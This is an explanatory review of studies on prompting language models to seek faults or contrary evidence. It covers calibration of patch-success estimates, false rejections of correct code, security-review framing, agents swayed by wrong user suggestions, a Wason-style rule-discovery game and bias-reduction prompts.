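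For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failing patches. But with only 22 and 27 successes, the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). Kaddour and colleagues say the prompt gives these two models a better signal, but these results don't establish that.

Even with the adversarial prompt, the estimates were poor forecasts, with Brier scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Predicting each model's actual success rate for every task would have done better, scoring 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The prompt did reduce the share of failing patches given at least a 70% chance of success, but it was still 45%, down from 72%.

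The adversarial reviews averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 each, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review. Any real improvement could come from reading more of the program rather than from looking for faults. Telling an ordinary reviewer to take as many steps would help show which was responsible. Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, with no search for faults, reduced its calibration error to 0.32, nearly as much as the adversarial prompt did.

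Kaddour and colleagues also argue that the prompt reduces false agreement between models. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In the adversarial reviews, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. But this compares forecasts made before the work with reviews made after it, so the change could come from seeing the patch. Lower estimates would also make the shared predictions more accurate, since most attempts failed.

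### Correct code that reviewers reject

The main danger of an adversarial prompt is that a reviewer asked to find faults will invent some. Kaddour and colleagues did not count how many working patches were rejected. Their only evidence on this is that the estimates for working patches fell by 5 to 11 points, which could push some of them below a developer's threshold for accepting a patch.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, directly measured how often models reject correct code. They gave five models short Python programs in matched pairs, one correct and one with a bug, along with a description of what the program should do. In the simplest version of the task, the model answered only yes or no to whether the program met the description. In the longest, a model that answered no also had to explain the fault and supply a corrected program. The table gives the results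 on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises.

| Model | Correct programs rejected, yes or no only | With explanation and fix | Faulty programs accepted, yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
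| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

With the longer prompt, every model accepted fewer faulty programs, but its wrong rejections rose by more than its wrong approvals fell. On another set of exercises, MBPP, GPT-4o's wrong approvals fell from 19 to almost none, while its wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451. A developer might accept hundreds of needless repairs to catch a few more faults in software that controls a medical device, but not in most other work.

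The longer prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have affected the verdict of a model that follows this order. The request for a fix may have suggested that something needed fixing. In 93% of the 61 cases where GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, it had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct.

Across all the models, about 48% of the explanations for wrong rejections were based on a supposed error in the program's logic, and 14% on a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style and speed were rare. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can allow several behaviours and the official solution implements only one of them.

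Jin and Chen tried to reduce wrong rejections by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's own tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overruled the rejection. On HumanEval, this cut the average rate of wrong rejections across models from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly increased wrong approvals for most models. However, a developer who already has tests that good has little need for the model's review. The result is therefore better evidence for running code than for a way to improve a reviewer that can only read it.

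These prompts never told the model to look for faults. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varied that instruction by asking eight models either to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them. Both versions used the same code and required the model to call it safe or vulnerable. The test included 435 C and C++ functions with a known security flaw and 435 matching functions without one.

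Asking for violations increased detections by 19.6 percentage points on average, but it also increased false alarms by 18.3 points. Precision hardly changed. Detections rose more than false alarms for Mistral Small 3 (26.0 points versus 15.3), but false alarms rose more than detections for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (23.4 versus 16.9), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

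Before a neutral request to review code, Shahriar and colleagues added either a reassuring statement that recognising safe code avoids delays or a warning that missing a flaw could lead to a security breach. On the C and C++ code, the reassuring statement lowered detections by 25 points compared with no statement, while the warning made almost no difference. A request to review code for security may already prompt the model to look for flaws, so removing reassuring language could matter more than adding warnings.

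There is still little evidence on how often reviewers told to look for faults reject working patches. Jin and Chen asked for explanations and repairs, and Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, which left little room for an investigation like the one that exposed the Open Library patch. None of these studies gave reviewers time to search a whole program for faults and then counted the working patches they rejected. A useful comparison would set each reviewer's threshold so that both catch the same share of failing patches, then count the working patches each rejects.

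### Looking for evidence against a suggested answer

An instruction to look for faults can also change which evidence an agent collects. Xiao and Yu tested this with the same kind of invented document collections they used for the dead-end searches. In one collection, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time support the correct author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later documents name Maren Corvane. The agent can search and open documents up to eight times in total. In some runs, the user also says they believe the answer is Corvane but are not sure, and asks the agent to check.

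This suggestion made six of the nine models much less accurate. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy. To find where the other six went wrong, Xiao and Yu recorded whether the search returned a document supporting the right answer, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent then answered.

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the right documents. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned a correct document in 76% of runs without a suggestion but only 20.5% of runs with one. With a suggestion, the share of its searches that included the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool matches keywords, so copying the name was enough to bring up the wrong documents. A search tool that relied less on exact words might have reduced this error.

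Qwen3-Next usually found a correct document but didn't open it. GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Haiku 4.5 usually opened one and were still more likely to give the wrong answer. In runs where MiniMax opened a correct document, it adopted the wrong name 45% of the time, up from 23%.

In the runs with a wrong suggestion, Xiao and Yu then told the agent either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source supporting each candidate it had seen. They tested six models.

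| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Main point of failure | Change when told to seek contrary evidence | Change when told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | Finding documents | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Finding documents | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | Opening documents | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | Answering after opening | −10.5 | −12.5 |
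| GLM-5 | 21.2 | Answering after opening | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | none | None | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Seeking contrary evidence helped four of the six models, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered nearly everything it had lost. Reading both sides helped less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate has already met that requirement.

Reading more of the contrary evidence did not always improve the answer. When MiniMax was told to seek this evidence, the share of its runs in which it opened a correct document rose by 7 percentage points, but it gave fewer correct answers. GLM-5 opened correct documents hardly more often, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points, so the instruction must have changed how it used the evidence. This gain was larger than the drop the suggestion had caused. Even without a suggestion, GLM-5 had declined to choose an answer in about a fifth of its runs, and the instruction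 may have helped it decide.

Every user suggestion in these runs was wrong, so an agent that rejected all of them would have done well. In other runs, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, but Xiao and Yu did not test whether the instructions would make an agent reject those too. Rejecting a correct suggestion is like rejecting a working patch, and testing for it requires the same kind of control.

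It is also unclear whether the error is confirmation bias, since the agent may have trusted the user. In another version, the agent stated its own guess before searching. This changed accuracy by less than 10 points in every model, and the change was significant only for GLM-5. An agent may therefore gain less accuracy from doubting its own first guess than from doubting a user's.

### Testing a guess that might be wrong

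In the experiments described so far, an agent or reviewer reads existing evidence. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied models that can create their own tests. They adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Participants proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each one fitted, and tried to work out the rule.

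Suppose the hidden rule is "any increasing numbers" and a player guesses "increasing even numbers". Testing 8, 10, 12 gets a yes under either rule, so it can't distinguish them. Testing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but this disproves the guess because the numbers aren't all even. The usual measure of confirmation bias in this game is the number of tests that don't fit the player's current guess divided by the number that do. A low ratio means that the player mostly looks for confirmation. The measure assumes that the hidden rule is broader than the guess, because when the rule is narrower, a test that fits the guess can also disprove it.

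Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games with each of 11 model setups, six that reasoned before answering and five that didn't. Each game lasted up to 45 rounds, and in each round the model stated a guess and proposed a test. The researchers compared ordinary instructions with two methods psychologists had developed for people. With "Think-in-Opposites", the model takes a property of its last set of numbers and proposes a set with the opposite property. With "Dual-Goal", it looks for two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, so a set that breaks one rule fits the other.

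The paper's headline figures are averages, with these prompts raising success from 42% to 56%, but the individual results show that they cover only the six setups with reasoning. The table gives averages for the setups with and without reasoning.

| | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six setups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five setups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

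With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rose from 41% to 61% under Think-in-Opposites. Its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.54, which means that guess-breaking tests went from about one in eight to one in three. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal reduced its success from 33% to 10%, perhaps because the more complicated task was too much for a model that had to answer immediately.

Models that tried to disprove their guesses more often tended to find more rules, but this can't be the whole explanation. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the model tried to disprove its guesses less often (its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14).

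The game also counts as a success if any guess in the 45 rounds is correct, and there is no penalty for wrong guesses. A prompt that produces more varied guesses would therefore raise the score even if the model could not identify the correct one. Unlike a reviewer that can only read a patch, the model also gets a reliable answer to every test, so if it wrongly identifies a fault, the next answer can correct it.

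Jhaveri and colleagues also recorded tests that Qwen3 models proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then finetuned models to propose the same tests without the special instructions. Models trained on their own tests did about as well as they had with the prompt. The training also helped on another puzzle, in which the player places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on, though it helped less than giving models the instructions for that puzzle directly.

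The training may also help models recover from mistakes in mathematics. The researchers gave the models difficult competition problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and let them try again up to five times. After the training, the 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 33%, and 40% of the BeyondAIME problems, up from 30%. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were smaller and not significant. These results show a greater ability to find another answer after a mistake, but not to notice the mistake, because the researchers always pointed it out.

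### General warnings about bias

The instructions to seek contrary evidence or reverse a property give the model something specific to do. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more general instructions intended to reduce bias, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in a list, raising a score for ignoring the order by 40.5%. But accuracy fell by 4.4% on a group of judgement biases that includes anchoring and the sunk cost effect. These results suggest that a warning that works for one bias may do nothing for another. The 4.4% fall is a small average over several biases, so it doesn't show that the instructions make sunk cost errors worse.

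Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction, on Llama and Qwen. It reduced their bias scores by 26% to 32%. Llama's score on 25 tests of general ability fell by less than a percentage point, but Qwen's fell by 19 points when it was steered against the judgement biases. Steering in random directions also reduced the bias scores, and the directions meant to represent bias did only 1.6% better, so most of the reduction may come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a bias.
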